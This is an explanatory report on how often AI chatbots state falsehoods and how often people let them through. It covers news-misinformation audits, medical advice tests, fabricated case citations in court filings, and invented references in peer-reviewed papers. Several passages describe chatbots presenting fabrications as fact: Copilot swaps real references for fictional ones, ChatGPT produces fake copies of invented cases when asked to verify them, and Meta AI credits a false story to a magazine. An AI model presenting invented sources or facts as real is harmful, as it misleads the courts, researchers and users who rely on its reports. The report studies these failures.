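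Access to sources should reduce the risk further, because evaluators can look up a claim instead of relying on memory. But people are less likely to look up something they feel sure about, so evaluators who have absorbed an error could miss it even when a quick search would give the correct answer. The crowdworkers and Wen's evaluators also missed many errors with sources available, mainly, it seems, because they had too little time to use them.

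There is direct evidence that people who evaluate AI text approve text that contains errors, but only indirect evidence that they come to believe those errors. No published study appears to have tested whether they do.

Such a study would be fairly easy to run. Paid evaluators would review AI answers with sources open, and researchers would plant false claims in the answers shown to half of the evaluators. A week later, everyone would review new answers that repeated those claims, again with sources open. If the evaluators who had seen the claims before approved them more often, they would have absorbed some of the errors. Recording who looked up each claim would show whether they had stopped checking because they thought they already knew the answer.

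## False AI statements accepted in courts, research and everyday use

In the laboratory, researchers can show people false statements and count who believes them, but the evidence from outside it is less direct. Researchers can audit chatbots to estimate how often people might encounter false statements. They can also look for AI errors that someone let through in court filings and published papers.

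### How often chatbots repeat false claims

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims online, regularly audits the leading chatbots. In January 2026 it tested 11 of them on ten false claims then spreading in the news. They repeated the claims more than 28% of the time, according to its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the rate was 18% in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025.

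NewsGuard chooses current claims from its own catalogue of provable falsehoods, so each audit is a different test. With only ten claims, two unusually convincing ones could move the rate by up to 20 percentage points. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that between the two August audits, developers made chatbots answer more questions instead of declining. A chatbot that declines to answer can't repeat a falsehood, so some of the rise may come from fewer refusals.

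For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American public broadcaster and NewsGuard took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran and wrote two questions about each. One was a neutral question about whether the event had happened, and the other was worded as if it had, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In July 2026, six chatbots with web access debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

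The remaining quarter includes muddled answers as well as complete failures. When asked about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the story to a French magazine that had never published it. It did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation, so a reader who stopped early would have missed this.

NPR compared how chatbots and search engines handle false stories. Chatbots were less likely than the first page of ordinary search results to leave a false story completely unchallenged. The AI summaries that appear above search results were the most likely of the three to do so.

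None of these rates describes ordinary use, because the auditors chose questions that were likely to produce false answers. Google made this objection to NPR's test, calling the questions "rare". Suppose someone asks a chatbot 1,000 questions in a year, and five of them are about false stories in circulation. At NewsGuard's rate, the chatbot would repeat a false story once or twice. If it also got 1% of the other 995 questions wrong, that would add about ten false answers that the audit doesn't measure.

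*AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a medical audit in which Tiller and colleagues asked five chatbots 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They judged 30% of the 250 answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition. The questions resembled ones that people really ask, such as whether sugar causes cancer, but the researchers deliberately tried to push the chatbots towards bad advice. The chatbots were also old by the time the results appeared in 2026. ChatGPT was running GPT-3.5, and none of the versions was newer than December 2024.

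Audits come closer to ordinary use when they test models on tasks people already give them. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. GPT-5.1 hallucinated 6.57% of its citations, which was worse than some earlier models. If errors at that rate were independent, a brief with ten citations would have a 49% chance of containing at least one hallucination. The errors probably cluster in some briefs, which would make the chance somewhat lower.

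### Fabricated cases in court

*AI Hallucination Cases*, a public record kept by the French lawyer and data scientist Charlotin, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on hallucinated material. Most entries involve citations of cases that don't exist. Charlotin had identified 206 cases by July 2025 (MPR News, 2025), 1,455 by 17 May 2026 and 2,184 by 10 October 2026. He added about five a day between the last two dates.

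Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 American entries. People representing themselves account for 885 and lawyers for 587. The lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and there were another 361 in 2026 by October. Courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the 587. Many of the others ended in a fine or a warning.

Liu and colleagues point out that many American court opinions are available only through commercial databases, so someone without a lawyer may have no free way to check a case. Lawyers are more likely to have access, but the research tools they pay for can hallucinate too. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a study that put the rate at 17% to 33%. Some of Charlotin's entries name products sold to lawyers.

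In 2025, Stephen Aarons, a defence lawyer in Santa Fe, New Mexico, took on the appeal of a man serving a life sentence for murder. He gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript of the trial and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary". The brief he filed was carelessly researched and contained police testimony that nobody had given and witnesses who did not exist. It also seems to have included made-up statements that the gunman wore dark pants and a white shirt.

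The New Mexico Supreme Court ordered Aarons to explain the brief and questioned him at a hearing in August 2026. In September it fined him $5,000, held him in contempt and said it would refer him to a disciplinary board, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Aarons called it an honest mistake and said he hadn't understood how much AI could hallucinate. A public defender has taken over the appeal.

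Cases like this prove that trained professionals sometimes put their names to false AI statements, but not how often. An entry exists only if someone noticed the error and a court then wrote about it. The 1,492 American entries imply about 1,660 filings with hallucinated material if 90% of such filings are recorded this way, and nearly 15,000 if only 10% are. Even the true number of bad filings would not give a rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI and check properly. The steep rise in entries since 2024 probably reflects more use of AI, but judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for fabricated cases.

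### Fabricated references in reviewed papers

An opposing lawyer gains from finding a fake citation, but reviewers of scientific papers gain very little from it and usually concentrate on the argument and results.

NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, gives each submission to at least three reviewers. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 of the papers accepted in 2025 and found 100 fabricated citations in 53 of them, or 1.1%. The NeurIPS board said that it had instructed reviewers to flag hallucinations that year, and that a wrong reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper's content (Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*).

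*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classified the 100 citations. Sixty-six were entirely made up, including an article by "John Smith and Jane Doe". Another 27 mixed real and false details, such as real authors with the wrong title. Four had a valid identifier or link that led to a different paper, so a reviewer who clicked on it would have found a real paper. Ansari argues that the citations got through because they looked plausible. That may be true of many, but the "John Smith and Jane Doe" citation suggests that some reviewers never read the reference list.

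Reviewers catch some fabrications. At the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), they found non-existent references in many submissions, which the organisers rejected. The organisers then ran an automated check on the papers they had already accepted, and had experts confirm each suspicious citation. According to the ACL statement, the check found more than 100 further papers that cited non-existent work, which the organisers also rejected.

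Two much larger audits cover ordinary journals and preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, tried to match 111 million references to real publications. Some references always fail to match because of typos or database gaps, so the researchers counted as hallucinations only the rise in the failure rate above its level before language models became common. By August 2025 this excess was 0.39% of references on the preprint server arXiv and 0.27% in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers. The researchers estimate that the four collections they studied gained 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025.

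Topaz and colleagues searched nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers for fabricated references. About one in 277 papers published in early 2026 contained at least one, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the affected papers.

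In both audits, the steepest rise began in mid-2024, but their estimates of its size differ greatly. The PubMed Central papers in Zhao's sample have about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means roughly 1,400 hallucinated references per 10,000 papers. That is about 24 times the 57 per 10,000 that Topaz's team found a few months later. The Topaz count is probably too low, because the team could verify only 97 million of about 125 million references. Zhao's estimate could be too high if anything besides hallucination has made references harder to match since 2022. The range of possible true figures is wide, but both audits put the figure well above zero and rising.

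Zhao and colleagues also estimated that about 79% of hallucinated references got past arXiv's moderators, who don't systematically check references. The team then compared 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions, and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. This second figure covers only papers that journals published, so if editors rejected other papers because of their references, the share that gets past journals is lower.

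Researchers count fabricated references because it is easy to check whether a paper exists. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity, told Retraction Watch that the more important problem is AI-generated citations that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete but not wholly invented. To find these, someone has to read each cited paper and compare it with the claim, and nobody has done that for millions of references.

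### Belief and inattention

An author can let a false statement into a brief or a paper without believing it. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) reports that the journal PNAS retracted a commentary on the ageing brain in July 2026 because most of its dozen or so references could not be found. The commentary's authors said they had asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn a list of PubMed identification numbers into formatted references and had not checked the output. They had apparently chosen real papers, which Copilot replaced with fictional ones.

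Belief is a more plausible explanation in the New Mexico case, because Aarons expected the summary to be reliable. But he might have filed the brief without taking in the summary's details or forming a view about the colour of the gunman's shirt.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers opposed a motion with at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the other side and the court questioned the decisions, the lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies, which also came from ChatGPT. The case shows the danger of checking a chatbot's claim with the same chatbot. The lawyers' response looks like belief, but the judge found "acts of conscious avoidance", meaning that they had avoided learning the truth, and fined them and their firm $5,000.

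In a later Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, the fake citations were removed from a filing, but the statements of law they had supported stayed in. In an experiment, this would look like reliance on misinformation, but the court called it a cover-up. We can't tell from a brief alone whether the person who filed it believed its legal claims or merely needed them to be true.

### How often people check

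There are few records of everyday errors because someone who takes a chatbot's bad advice about vitamins leaves no court decision or retraction behind. There is also little direct evidence of how often people check a chatbot's answers. Company logs could show how often users open the sources that an answer cites, but users can open a source without checking the answer against it, and some already know enough to spot an error. Even users who read the sources can't always confirm an answer. In research that NPR cites, about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries had no support in the cited pages. Most of these claims simply lacked a citation, so many of them may have been true.

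The closest survey evidence comes from *GhostCite* (2026), which obtained valid answers from 94 researchers recruited through social media and emails to authors and conference reviewers. According to Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, 41.5% copied and pasted references in BibTeX, a standard format, without checking them. This is only indirect evidence about chatbots, since researchers also get BibTeX entries from journals and search engines, where fabrications are much rarer. Respondents may also be more careful than people who ignored the survey, and some will not admit to being careless.

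The audits of published papers can't fill the gap, because they don't reveal how many references came from a chatbot. Let *s* be the share of references that authors take from a language model, *h* the share of those that are hallucinated, and *c* the share of hallucinations that someone catches before the paper appears. The share of published references that are hallucinated is then

*s* × *h* × (1 − *c*).

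About 0.39% of references in arXiv papers were hallucinated. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments in which models hallucinated between 19.9% and 91.4% of references. The arXiv figure alone doesn't show how many hallucinated references people catch, because it also depends on how many references researchers take from models. If models hallucinate 20% of the references they supply and researchers take a tenth of their references from models, people must be catching about 80% of the hallucinations. If researchers take only a fiftieth from models, people are catching almost none.

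Checking also fails sometimes. Topaz told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that he began his audit after using a chatbot to polish a commentary. He studies medical AI and knew that chatbots hallucinate, so he checked every reference. He still missed a fake one that the chatbot had inserted, and it stayed in through several rounds of revision until a journal editor asked about it.
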